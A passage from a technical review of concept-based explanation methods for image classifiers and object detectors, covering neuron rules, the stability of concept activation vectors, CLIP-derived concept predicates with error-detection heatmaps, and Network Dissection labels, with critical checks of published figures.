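| Circle (0, 6, 8, 9) | 69.78% | 70.73% | 99.06% |

None of the four chosen concepts made the top ten, and "1 and 6" did better than "9 and 6". Formica and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning. The ranking is too unstable to support that conclusion, because "line" missed the top ten by less than one point, and retraining alone had moved "2 and 7" by almost 18 points.

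The experiment is more useful as a control for the concept names. FGA finds a precise rule with high recall for "1 and 6", two digits that few people would group together, so an equally good rule for "Line" is no evidence that the network detects lines. The tree can find a rule for an arbitrary set of classes because the network has learned to tell the classes apart, and the experimenter adds the name.

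In M-DNN1, a rule for a combined concept may cover only one of its digits. The "Line" rule has a test recall of 28.73%, while each of the digits 1, 4 and 7 makes up at least 31% of the "Line" images in the standard test set, so every image that satisfies the rule could be a 1. The same is possible for "2 and 7", for "9 and 6" and for all three pairs of lymphoma types. Counting the digits among the images that satisfy each rule would show whether it covers more than one.

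### Joining rules with "or"

If a concept is spread over several pure leaves, the obvious remedy is to use more than one of them. In 2026 Formica and colleagues introduced ensembles, which join several rules for the same concept:

(conditions of rule 1) or (conditions of rule 2) or … ⇒ concept present

Since the leaves of one tree never overlap, no image can satisfy two of its rules. If P images show the concept and rule i correctly covers TPᵢ of them, then

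recall of the ensemble = (TP₁ + TP₂ + …) / P = recall₁ + recall₂ + …

This would fail for rules from different layers, because the same image could satisfy several of them. The team therefore built each ensemble from a single layer.

Precision can't be added this way. In an example from the paper, 4,000 of 7,203 images show a concept. One rule covers 2,900 of them and 31 images without the concept. A second rule covers the other 1,100 and 221 images without it. Adding the counts gives the last row.

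| | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2,900 | 31 | 98.94% | 72.5% |
| Rule 2 | 1,100 | 221 | 83.27% | 27.5% |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | 4,000 | 252 | 94.07% | 100.0% |

The joint precision is an average of the two precisions, weighted by the number of images that satisfy each rule. An imprecise rule therefore lowers the joint precision only slightly if few images satisfy it. Here, adding the second rule completes the coverage but multiplies the number of false positives by eight.

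Formica and colleagues compared several ways of deciding how many rules to join. They chose the ten rules with the highest recall on the training images, as a compromise between coverage and length.

| Network | Recall, one rule | Recall, ten rules | Precision, one rule | Precision, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-DNN1 | 59.55% | 85.31% | 99.72% | 98.83% |
| L-DNN1 | 53.86% | 84.68% | 99.59% | 98.91% |
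| L-DNN2 | 88.84% | 98.72% | 99.63% | 98.24% |

Recall rose by 25.76 points for M-DNN1 and 30.81 for L-DNN1, while precision fell by 0.89 and 0.69 points. The largest gain for M-DNN1 was for "Line", from 28.11% to 85.41%, because most of the missing images were in other pure leaves. With ensembles, M-DNN1 also did about as well as M-DNN3 did with single rules (85.31% against 85.54%). This supports the view that much of the difference between the two networks came from how the trees divided the images.

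The paper calls the loss of precision negligible, but whether it is depends on the use. For M-DNN1, the share of wrong conclusions among the images that satisfy a rule roughly quadrupled, from 0.28% to 1.17%. For the digit 7, for example, all the errors came from the extra rules. The standard test set has 1,028 sevens, and the reported percentages imply that the single rule covered 526 of them without an error, while the ensemble covered 846 and made 16 errors. The nine extra rules together therefore had a precision of 320/336, or about 95%. This is still very good, but the largest leaves for the road-scene detector were already much less precise, and smaller leaves might be even less so.

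Longer rules are also harder to understand. The single rules for M-DNN1 had about 20 conditions on average, and the ten-rule ensembles had just under 200. An ensemble needed about 780 to reach 95% recall on the training images. An ensemble that joins all the pure leaves for a concept simply reproduces the decision tree. A monitor can easily check 780 conditions, but an engineer who wants to know why the network classified an image as a 7 would learn very little from them.

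## Stability of concept vectors in object detectors

A neuron rule describes a box in a layer's activation space, whereas a concept vector describes a direction. Formica and colleagues found that retraining a network can change a rule's recall considerably. Learning the same concept twice from the same network, without retraining it, can give different concept vectors. If an engineer uses one of them to explain why a detector missed a pedestrian, the other might support a different explanation.

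### Learning a direction from examples

To learn a vector for "striped", an engineer records one layer's activations z for some images with stripes and some without. A linear classifier then looks for weights v and a constant b such that

v·z + b > 0 for images with the concept, and v·z + b < 0 for the others

The boundary between the activations of images with the concept and those of the other images is flat. The vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the side with the concept. Dividing v by its length gives the concept vector. Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as part of Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). A simpler alternative subtracts the average activations of the other images from the average activations of the images with the concept.

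*FastCAV* (2025) follows Kim and colleagues in treating poor separation as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Probing the Probes* that the layer may instead encode the concept in a way that no flat boundary can capture.

In a convolutional layer, a full-size vector has a separate weight for every channel at every position, much as the YOLOv4-Tiny rules treated every position as its own neuron. Averaging each channel over all positions first gives a channel vector, with one weight per channel wherever the concept appears. Averaging over the channels instead gives a position vector, with one weight per position. In a layer with 256 channels on a 40-by-40 grid, the full-size vector would have 409,600 weights, the channel vector 256 and the position vector 1,600.

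Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi published in 2018, also marks where in the image the concept lies. It applies one set of channel weights at each position (i, j) of the grid:

p(i, j) = σ(v·z(i, j) + b)

Here z(i, j) lists the activations of all channels at that position, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image and keeping the positions above 0.5 gives a mask. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area that at least one covers. The training images therefore need outlines of the concept. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classifier has to be this simple because people can find the concept in the raw image, so a powerful enough classifier could find it even in a layer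 that merely copied its input.

### From a vector to a detection

The influence of a concept on an output y is the rate at which y rises when the layer's activations move along v:

influence = ∇y(z)·v

The gradient ∇y(z) gives the rate at which y changes with each activation. With a gradient of (3, −1) and a vector v of (0.6, 0.8), the influence is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so a step of 0.1 along v raises the output by about 0.1. For a classifier, the TCAV score is the share of a class's images on which the influence is positive. This is evidence for the use claim only for small steps and only if v represents the concept.

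For a detector, the calculation starts from the class score of one box. Missed objects need an extra step, because the detector discards most of its raw boxes before it reports any. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, go back to the raw boxes, pick the one that best overlaps the missed person and calculate the influence on its class score.

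### Retraining on the same concept

Mikriukov and colleagues tested three detectors (YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0). All six designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's detectors. For the classifiers, the concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots. For the detectors, the team used an automatic method to find recurring patterns in YOLOv5s's activations on large pictures of people. They inspected 30 of these patterns and kept three, which they named "legs", "head" and "torso". They made each example by pasting one to five image patches of a concept onto random noise.

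They learned every vector 15 times with different starting conditions, using 80 examples per concept for training and 20 for validation. Their stability metric for a concept in a layer is a product:

stability = separability × consistency

Separability is the average F1 score of the 15 classifiers, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Consistency is the average cosine similarity over all 105 pairs of vectors:

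cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁·v₂ / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The table compares the shallowest layer tested with the layer where channel vectors were most stable. (Two entries, the separability for YOLOv5s in layer 6 and the consistency for Faster R-CNN in layer 9, follow from the other published figures by division.)

| Network and layer | Consistency, channel vectors | Separability, channel vectors | Stability, channel vectors | Stability, full-size vectors |
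|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, 1 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv5s, 6 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Faster R-CNN, 1 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Faster R-CNN, 9 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| SSD, 1 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| SSD, 6 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50, 1 of 7 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50, 5 of 7 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

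Full-size vectors in the detectors' shallow layers are hardly reproducible. In the first YOLOv5s layer their consistency is 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between the vectors from two attempts. This is probably because the vectors have far more weights than there are training images, so many different boundaries separate the examples equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw this directly in ResNet50, where a classifier trained on 100 images separated them perfectly for all 148 concepts.

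Channel vectors are highly reproducible even in the first layer, but they separate the concepts poorly there, probably because shallow layers respond mostly to colours and textures rather than body parts. Those from Faster R-CNN's first layer have an F1 score of 0.53. If the three concepts were equally common in the test images, answering "present" every time would give an F1 score of 0.5, with a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. Position vectors show the gap between consistency and accuracy even more clearly. In ResNet50's last layer, their consistency is 0.98 but their F1 score is 0.42.

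Averaging over positions thus effectively reduces inconsistency, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend channel vectors as the default. Using more examples also helps. They advise at least 40 to 60 per concept, since 80 were usually only slightly better.

The high scores for YOLOv5s call for some caution because its best layer is one of the three from which the team mined the body-part patterns. The test therefore used concepts that this layer was already known to pick out. However, SSD did almost as well on the same concepts, which suggests that this gave YOLOv5s only a small advantage.

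### Does the influence keep its sign?

Tiny changes to an image can alter the gradient, and with it the measured influence of a concept. To see how much this matters, Mikriukov and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from 50 copies of the image with added noise. One metric was the share of cases in which both gradients gave the influence the same sign. The other, concept attribution deviation, measures the change in size, summed over all concepts and retrained vectors:

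CAD = Σ|ordinary influence − smoothed influence| / Σ|ordinary influence|

The signs agreed in at least 90% of cases in every layer tested. In YOLOv5s, the worst result was for full-size vectors in the fifth layer, where 183 of 2,136 signs changed. The size of the influence was less stable. For full-size vectors in ResNet50, the deviation was 31.3% in the first layer and 0.7% in the last. In YOLOv5s, it was around 30% in the shallow layers and still 14.1% in the deepest. The team therefore recommends SmoothGrad for shallow layers, although it takes more than 50 times as much computation.

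This experiment holds each vector fixed while the gradient varies, so it does not measure whether a retrained vector would give the same influence. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied that question for classifiers, language models and vision-language models, but not for detectors. They kept the concept examples fixed and drew N random images to contrast with them. As N grew, the variance of the vectors fell roughly as 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling in most settings.

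The explanation lies in counting signs. Let m be the influence on an image that an unlimited number of random images would give. With N random images, the measured influence varies around m with a standard deviation of about s/√N, so the chance that it comes out positive is

P(influence > 0) ≈ Φ(m√N / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is a tenth of s, the chance is 84% for N = 100 and 99.9% for N = 900. But if m is zero, it is 50% for every N. Suppose that this is true of a fifth of the images in a class and that their signs always change together. The TCAV score could then be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, however precise the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several independent runs, which does reduce its variance.

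The choice of comparison images also affects what the sign of an influence means. Mikriukov and colleagues trained each vector to separate one concept from the other two, so their "dots" vector partly represents "no stripes". In ResNet50's last layer, exactly 500 of the 1,500 influences on 500 zebra images were positive. This would happen if stripes always counted towards "zebra" and dots and zigzags always counted against it, but the network could produce the same result without using dots at all.

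### Body parts and a person's size

An engineer can also check whether the vectors for different concepts relate to each other in ways that make sense. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) did this for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object. She used Net2Vec but changed the training procedure, because the original settings gave an average IoU below 0.05 for object parts, a score that marking the entire image as the concept would also achieve.

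The similarities between concept vectors were plausible. None was negative, hands were close to arms and feet to legs, and eyes differed most from the rest. But part of this pattern probably comes from the labels. Schwalbe drew the masks from joints marked in photographs, using a line for an arm or leg and a dot at the wrist or ankle for a hand or foot. A hand's dot lies at the end of the arm's line, so the two concepts share some labelled pixels. Training the arm vector on masks that stop short of the wrist would show how much of the similarity remains.

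For the size test, Schwalbe estimated each person's height from the distances between joints and formed three groups: people whose full height would be 20 to 38%, 38 to 71% and 71 to 133% of the image height. Vectors trained on all sizes showed no bias towards any group beyond what the IoU measure itself would cause, as it penalises errors on small objects more. In the best layers, vectors trained on a single group had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and those for the smallest people deviated most. Training on only one size sometimes made the results for that size worse, which is good evidence that the networks share at least part of a body part's representation across sizes.

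Schwalbe concludes that the representations are mostly independent of size. But a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees, and some similarity was inevitable because the images of each group were also part of the full set. Comparing vectors from two random halves of one size group would give a baseline. The test also left out people shorter than 20% of the image height. The average adult in nuImages is only 8% as tall as the image, so the result does not cover a typical nuImages pedestrian. The figures of Mikriukov and colleagues do not cover one either, because they took their body parts from boxes of at least 20,000 pixels and varied the patch size by only 10%.

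### Reproducible and wrong

An unstable vector cannot be a reliable explanation, because its meaning changes from one attempt to the next. A stable vector can also be unreliable, because every attempt can make the same mistake. Suppose that a layer has one neuron for cars and one for roads, and that every training image with a car also shows a road, while the other images show neither. The activations are (1, 1) with a car and (0, 0) without, so subtracting the average activation without a car from the average with one always gives the vector (1, 1). This vector is perfectly stable, but it gives the same score to a car on a lawn, (1, 0), and an empty road, (0, 1).

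Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how much concept vectors in ResNet50 can rely on such shortcuts. They first trained vectors for 148 kinds of object, which detected the objects with an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. For each object, they then collected 50 images without the object that the first vector misclassified as containing it, and trained a second vector to separate these from other images without the object. Although the second vectors were trained without any examples of the object, they detected it with 74% accuracy. Their average cosine similarity to the first vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

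The team also replaced the backgrounds of the test images. The accuracy of channel vectors from an ordinary classifier fell from 84.8% to 57.1%. Some of this drop may be because pasted images look unnatural, but the accuracy of channel vectors trained on outlines of the objects fell only from 72.8% to 60.7%. The lowest accuracy on new backgrounds, 53.5%, came from full-size vectors made by subtracting averages. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this method to anyone who needs a stable vector, because it gives the least variation for a given amount of computation.

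Schwalbe and colleagues confirmed the problem in 2025 in two detectors, YOLOv5s and the transformer-based DETR, and in five classifiers. They trained Net2Vec vectors on ordinary photographs, then cut out the objects in the test images and pasted them onto other scenes. The table gives the relative change in IoU compared with a random mix of scenes, averaged over the late layers of all seven networks.

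| Concept | On roads | Among machinery | On open land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −2.3% | −6.9% | −2.3% |
| Car | −6.8% | −27.5% | +10.3% |
| Street sign | −9.7% | −19.7% | +8.3% |
| Horse | −0.1% | −15.1% | +4.0% |
| Red fox | −0.9% | −15.4% | +2.7% |

The paper warns particularly about animals on roads, but the loss there is tiny for horses and foxes. The drop among machinery is much larger and affects nearly every concept, so the cause is probably that cluttered backgrounds make any object hard to outline. The losses for cars and street signs on roads are more surprising, since both are normally found there.

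The study also supports the older finding about shallow layers, with an average IoU of 0.23 in early layers, 0.38 in middle layers and 0.45 in late ones. Training on random backgrounds produced clearly different vectors, which did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original images. Replacing the background once per training image was enough. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the detectors themselves fail on the backgrounds where the concept vectors do badly.

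## Concepts supplied by a vision-language model

Neuron rules and concept vectors both need labelled example images. Mangal and colleagues avoid most of the labelling by taking their concepts from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. When an engineer types the word "metallic", CLIP supplies a direction for it. But this direction lies in CLIP's activation space, and the engineer wants to understand a different network.

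### Linking two activation spaces

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each outputs a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brought the embedding of each image close to that of its caption. This lets CLIP classify images without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. An engineer writes a caption such as "a photo of a truck" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

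The network under study also has an encoder, which turns an image x into a list of activations w(x), followed by a classification head that computes the class scores from them. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple formula can predict CLIP's image embedding fairly well from the activations of very different networks:

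z = Mw + d

This is an affine map, in which M is a matrix and d is a constant vector. To find them, the engineer runs the same N training images through both models and minimises the average squared distance between the prediction and CLIP's actual embedding g(x):

(1/N) Σ ‖Mw(x) + d − g(x)‖²

None of these images needs a label. For each concept, Mangal and colleagues inserted the word into dozens of caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of a …" and "a photo of a … object", and averaged the embeddings of the resulting captions. Call this average q. The predicate "metallic > ears" is true for an image if

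cos(z, q_metallic) > cos(z, q_ears)

Because the predicate compares two concepts, nobody has to decide how metallic an image must be to count as metallic. Both cosines are divided by the length of z, which cancels out. If u is the difference between the two concept embeddings after scaling each to length 1, the predicate is true whenever u·z > 0. Substituting the affine map gives

(Mᵀu)·w + u·d > 0

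This is a flat boundary in the network's activation space, like the one that defines a concept vector, but its direction comes from captions and the affine map instead of labelled examples.

### Specifying and verifying properties

Mangal and colleagues tried the method on RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, including trucks, ships, cats and frogs. The concepts were 18 attributes that annotators had marked in the images, such as wheels, ears and "wet". The network was a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with an accuracy of 96.73% on the test images. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 98.79%.

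The team counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images showed it. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates that should hold for trucks, such as "wheels > wings". The ten classes together have 522 such predicates. An expert could write such a list without labelling any images. On the test images, the predicates for trucks usually held, except for those involving the concept "text".

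High frequencies do not rule out exceptions, so the team also tried to prove properties of the form

prediction is "truck" ⇒ wheels > ears

A solver searches for activations w that produce the prediction "truck" but violate the predicate. ResNet18's head is a single linear layer and the predicate is also linear in w, so each search takes at most a few seconds. The proofs about TaxiNet circuits were slower because they had to cover the computation in every layer, starting from the image.

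The solver searched boxes in activation space. The largest box for trucks ran from the lowest to the highest value of each of the 512 activations among images the network classified as trucks. A second box used only the correctly classified images. The smallest boxes, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars, used groups of images that shared a pattern of neuron activations.

The properties held only in small regions. Violations were weaker in the smaller boxes, but at least one property failed in every box except three, each of which contained a single point. When the team tested CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every property.

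These failures are hard to interpret because a box contains many combinations of activations that no image produces. For example, if two activations are always equal and range from 0 to 1, their box also contains the point (1, 0). A proof covers every real image whose activations lie in the box, but a counterexample may not correspond to any image. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such combinations.

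### Semantic heatmaps and the location of faults

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same network and concepts but counted how often each predicate holds. They display the result as a semantic heatmap, a grid with 18 rows and 18 columns. Each cell shows the share of a set of images in which the row's concept is stronger than the column's. Of the 324 predicates, 18 compare a concept with itself, and the rest form 153 mirrored pairs. For a single image, the grid is equivalent to a ranking of the 18 concepts.

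The team also tested whether errors arise in the encoder or in the head. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For each of these 145, the team gave the mapped activations Mw + d to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. If the classifier misclassified the image, they attributed the error to the encoder. If it classified it correctly, the activations evidently still contained the necessary information, so they attributed the error to the head. They attributed 61 errors (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head.

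To check the method, they damaged the network on purpose by randomising the weights of a few neurons:

| Damaged part | Errors placed in the encoder | Errors placed in the head | Share placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, all convolutional layers | 4,271 | 405 | 91% |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 | 98% |
| Encoder, third residual block only | 1,183 | 3,064 | 28% |

The first two results are encouraging, although the damaged networks were wrong on more than 90% of the roughly 5,000 test images, which is no better than guessing. The third result is a serious problem, because the method placed 72% of the errors in an intact head when only one block of the encoder was damaged.

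CLIP's zero-shot classifier picks the class k with the highest value of q_k·(Mw + d), where q_k is the class's caption embedding scaled to length 1. This value is also linear in w, so the mapped classifier is a second linear head on the same activations. A "head error" is an image that the second head gets right and the original head gets wrong. Two heads trained in different ways will disagree on some borderline images, so some of the 84 head errors may be ordinary disagreement. Training several new heads on the same activations and counting how many of the 163 errors each one corrects would give a baseline.

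The encoder errors need a different control, which is to check whether ResNet18 itself classifies the image correctly. If it does and the mapped classifier fails, the fault must lie in the map or in CLIP's captions, because the original head classified the image correctly from the same activations. Hu and colleagues do not report how often this happens. If it is common, many of the 61 encoder errors may be map errors.

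For trucks, Hu and colleagues compared the heatmaps of misclassified images with the heatmap of correctly classified ones. The average cell differed by 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors, a gap they attribute to the heatmaps describing the encoder's output. However, there were eight images with encoder errors and 14 with head errors, and small groups vary more by chance. If a predicate holds for 90% of trucks, the share in a random group of eight will differ from 0.9 by 0.086 on average, and in a group of 14 by 0.066. They also conclude that the network has particular trouble with wheels and text, based on predicates that differ by 0.25 to 0.45, or two to four images in a group of eight.

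The split was clearer for errors caused by adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, ResNet18's accuracy fell to zero, and the method attributed 93.27% of the errors to the encoder. This is plausible because the attack can affect the head only through the activations, and it evidently changed them enough that both linear heads misclassified the images.

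The network's accuracy of 96.3% under a second attack is weak evidence of robustness, although Hu and colleagues describe the network as robust to that attack. The attack limited the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole image to 8/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first attack allows a change up to 388 times as large by the same measure.

### Detecting errors with heatmaps

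A heatmap can also serve as a run-time check. For each class, Hu and colleagues made one heatmap from clean images that the network classified correctly and another from adversarial images that it wrongly assigned to the class. They set each cell to 1 if its value was at least 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. The check flags a new image if its grid has a higher intersection over union with the adversarial heatmap than with the clean one. To detect ordinary misclassifications, they used misclassified images instead of adversarial ones.

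They built the heatmaps from 75% of the test images and evaluated the check on the rest. They chose a threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy. If they used the evaluation images to choose it, the results are somewhat too good. PGD, FAB and FGSM are standard attack methods.

| Type of error | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 5.0% |
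| FGSM | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| PGD, limit on total change | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Misclassifications, published total | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Misclassifications, average of the ten classes | 73.8% | 27.8% |

Each clean image had one attacked version, so the accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images the check lets through. For the first four rows, accuracy is between 74% and 84%, which is consistent with the paper's figure of about 80%.

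The figures for misclassifications are inconsistent. None of the ten classes has a detection rate below 50%, so their combined rate cannot be 16.3%. The published total must come from a different calculation or contain a mistake. The class figures are also imprecise, because the evaluation included only about 41 misclassified images, an average of about four per class. The 80% rate for trucks probably means four out of five.

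With either set of figures, only about 8 to 10% of the flagged images would be errors, because the network misclassifies just 33 images in 1,000. With the class averages, the check would catch 24 of these errors and flag 269 correct classifications. With the published total, it would catch 5 and flag 47. For the class "equine", which covers horses and similar animals, the check flagged 92% of the correct classifications.

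Hu and colleagues did not compare the check with any other detector, but their figures allow a comparison with flagging every image on which CLIP and ResNet18 disagree. This would catch at least 145 of ResNet18's 163 errors (89%). CLIP made about 60 errors on the test set, 18 of them on images that ResNet18 also got wrong, so there would be about 42 false alarms among more than 4,800 correct classifications (less than 1%). Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow to run during operation, whereas their check needs only the affine map.

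A fairer comparison would use a signal that is equally easy to compute, such as the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) included this baseline in *CAFD*, which addresses the related task of choosing which unlabelled images to inspect to find as many distinct faults as possible. For each concept, they computed the network's error rate on training images with that concept. A logistic regression then combined these error rates with the network's outputs, its uncertainty and the labels of similar training images.

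When selecting 1% of the images, the combined method found 75% of the faults it could have found on CIFAR-10, 78% on CIFAR-100 and 81% on ImageNet. Ranking images by the network's highest class probability found 55%, 65% and 74%. The best competing method on each dataset found 68%, 68% and 76%. These results support combining several signals but do not isolate the contribution of the concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that the concept scores were among the most influential inputs to the regression. Rerunning the method without these scores would show how many faults they help to find.

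### CLIP, the map or the network

A predicate's value depends on the network's activations, the affine map and CLIP's concept embeddings, so a problem in any of them can make it false. Because predicates such as "text > tail" fail, Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet18 struggles to identify text on trucks. But Mangal and colleagues had already found that the "text" predicates do poorly when applied to CLIP's image embeddings, without ResNet18. The weakness is therefore probably in CLIP or the captions.

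Both teams judged the map by its mean squared error of 0.963 and its R² of 0.786 on the test images. R² is the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the map reproduces. The two figures are probably the same measurement in two forms, because Moayeri and colleagues rescale activations to a variance of 4.5 before fitting the map, and 1 − 0.963/4.5 = 0.786. R² averages over the whole embedding, while a predicate depends on a single direction u. If the 21% of the variation that the map misses lies mostly along u, the predicate will be unreliable despite the high R². A more informative test would count how often a predicate gives the same answer for the mapped activations and for CLIP's embedding of the same image.

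A disagreement between CLIP and a vision network has more than one possible explanation. Mangal and colleagues show an image of a plane that CLIP classifies correctly, but that both ResNet18 and the mapped classifier label as a ship. They take this as evidence that the two models' activation spaces do not align perfectly. The method of Hu and colleagues would count the same pattern as an encoder error. ResNet18's encoder may have lost the information, or it may have kept it in a form that no affine map can recover.

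Even a map that fits the data perfectly can mislead. For example, a network might have a single activation w, which is 1 for trucks and 0 for cats, while CLIP's embedding has two numbers, one for wheels and one for ears, and is (1, 0) for trucks and (0, 1) for cats. The map z = (w, 1 − w) then fits these images with an R² of 1. Under this map, the predicate "wheels > ears" is true for every truck, even one whose wheels are hidden. The network has no separate representation of wheels, but its truck activation maps to CLIP's wheels value because trucks and wheels always occurred together. The same thing could happen in RIVAL10, where each relevant concept appears in more than 70% of a class's images.

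Moayeri and colleagues compared mapped concept scores with RIVAL10's independent attribute labels, image by image, for a ResNet-50 and 28 attributes. The average AUROC was 0.8, meaning that a random image with the attribute scored higher than a random image without it about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Parts such as wheels did best and colours did worst. This supports the information claim for many attributes, but the comparison mixes classes, and knowing that an image shows a truck makes it easy to guess that it shows wheels. Colours are a stricter test because they probably vary more within a class. RIVAL10's labels also make it possible to remove the influence of the class, for example by comparing trucks that show text with trucks that do not.

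How well CLIP recognises concepts depends on the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares concept labels from several vision-language models with expert labels. The models did best on bird photographs. CLIP did better than the others on Shapes3d, a collection of computer-generated shapes, but its precision and recall there were barely above 30%.

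Classification accuracy alone can hide such errors. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that first compute concept scores and then predict the class from those scores alone. On generated images of coloured and textured shapes, a model trained on CLIP's concept labels reached 99% classification accuracy but only 56% concept accuracy. When the team instead used correct labels with 25% flipped at random, concept accuracy was 98%. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, but CLIP's do not, because it repeats the same kind of mistake. CLIP may do better on photographs, which more closely resemble its training data.

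Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, classifiers with the same number of random directions were about as accurate as those with named concepts. The heatmaps need this control too. An engineer could replace the 18 concept embeddings with 18 random vectors and run the error detection again. If the detection still reached 74 to 84% accuracy on adversarial images, the names would add nothing to it.

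Testing whether the network uses wheels to recognise trucks requires an intervention. RIVAL10 includes outlines of the attributes, so an experimenter could paint out the wheels and leave the rest of the truck unchanged. If the predicates involving wheels stopped holding while those for "metallic" still held, the wheel predicates would be tracking wheels specifically. If the score for "truck" also fell, and fell more than it did after painting out an equally large area elsewhere, this would support the claim that the network uses wheels to recognise trucks. Neither Mangal and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues ran such an experiment.

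### From photographs to safety-critical images

RIVAL10 is a general image set, so any claim that these methods make aircraft, cars or medical devices safer is an extrapolation. The method may also be harder to apply in those settings. Hu and colleagues found that the accuracy of their version of CLIP fell to 14.8% when they changed image brightness, which varies greatly on a taxiway. Moayeri and colleagues found that most networks they mapped to CLIP recognised digits only slightly better than by guessing, and an engineer would need digit recognition for runway signs.

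The map may also be worse for a taxiing network. Hu and colleagues advise that the two activation spaces have a similar number of dimensions, but CLIP's embedding has 512 and the largest dense layer in Boeing's TaxiNet has only 100 neurons. An affine map from that layer can reach at most a 100-dimensional subspace of CLIP's space, and the directions for "skid marks" or "centre line" might lie mostly outside it.

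## Labels for single neurons and the scores that test them

A semantic heatmap uses a whole layer of activations. Many studies instead attach a concept to one neuron, such as "table lamp" to unit 13 of a place classifier. The label works like a rule that if the neuron is strongly active, the concept is present. With over a thousand candidate concepts, one will always fit a neuron best, even if none fits it well. An engineer therefore needs a score that shows whether the best-fitting concept is a good label.

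### Labels from overlapping regions

For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues merged several annotated image collections into one, called Broden. Its concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and annotators had outlined most of the objects and parts pixel by pixel. The method runs every image through the network and records each channel's grid of activations. For each channel, it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the image and marks the regions above the threshold as active. For every concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the active regions and the concept's outlines, which is their shared area divided by their combined area, with both areas totalled over the whole dataset. The channel's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

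This is a low bar, because if the active regions and the concept cover equally large areas, an overlap of 8% of each is enough to reach 0.04. But high scores are often impossible because the active regions are so small. A concept that covers 10% of the total area can't score above 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, even if the channel is active only inside it. The IoU therefore depends on the size of the concept as well as the quality of the label.

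Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The percentages exclude units whose human description raters had rejected, 62 of 256 in the last layer. Raters saw only regions where the unit was highly active, so they could not notice lamps that failed to activate a "lamp" unit.

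### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

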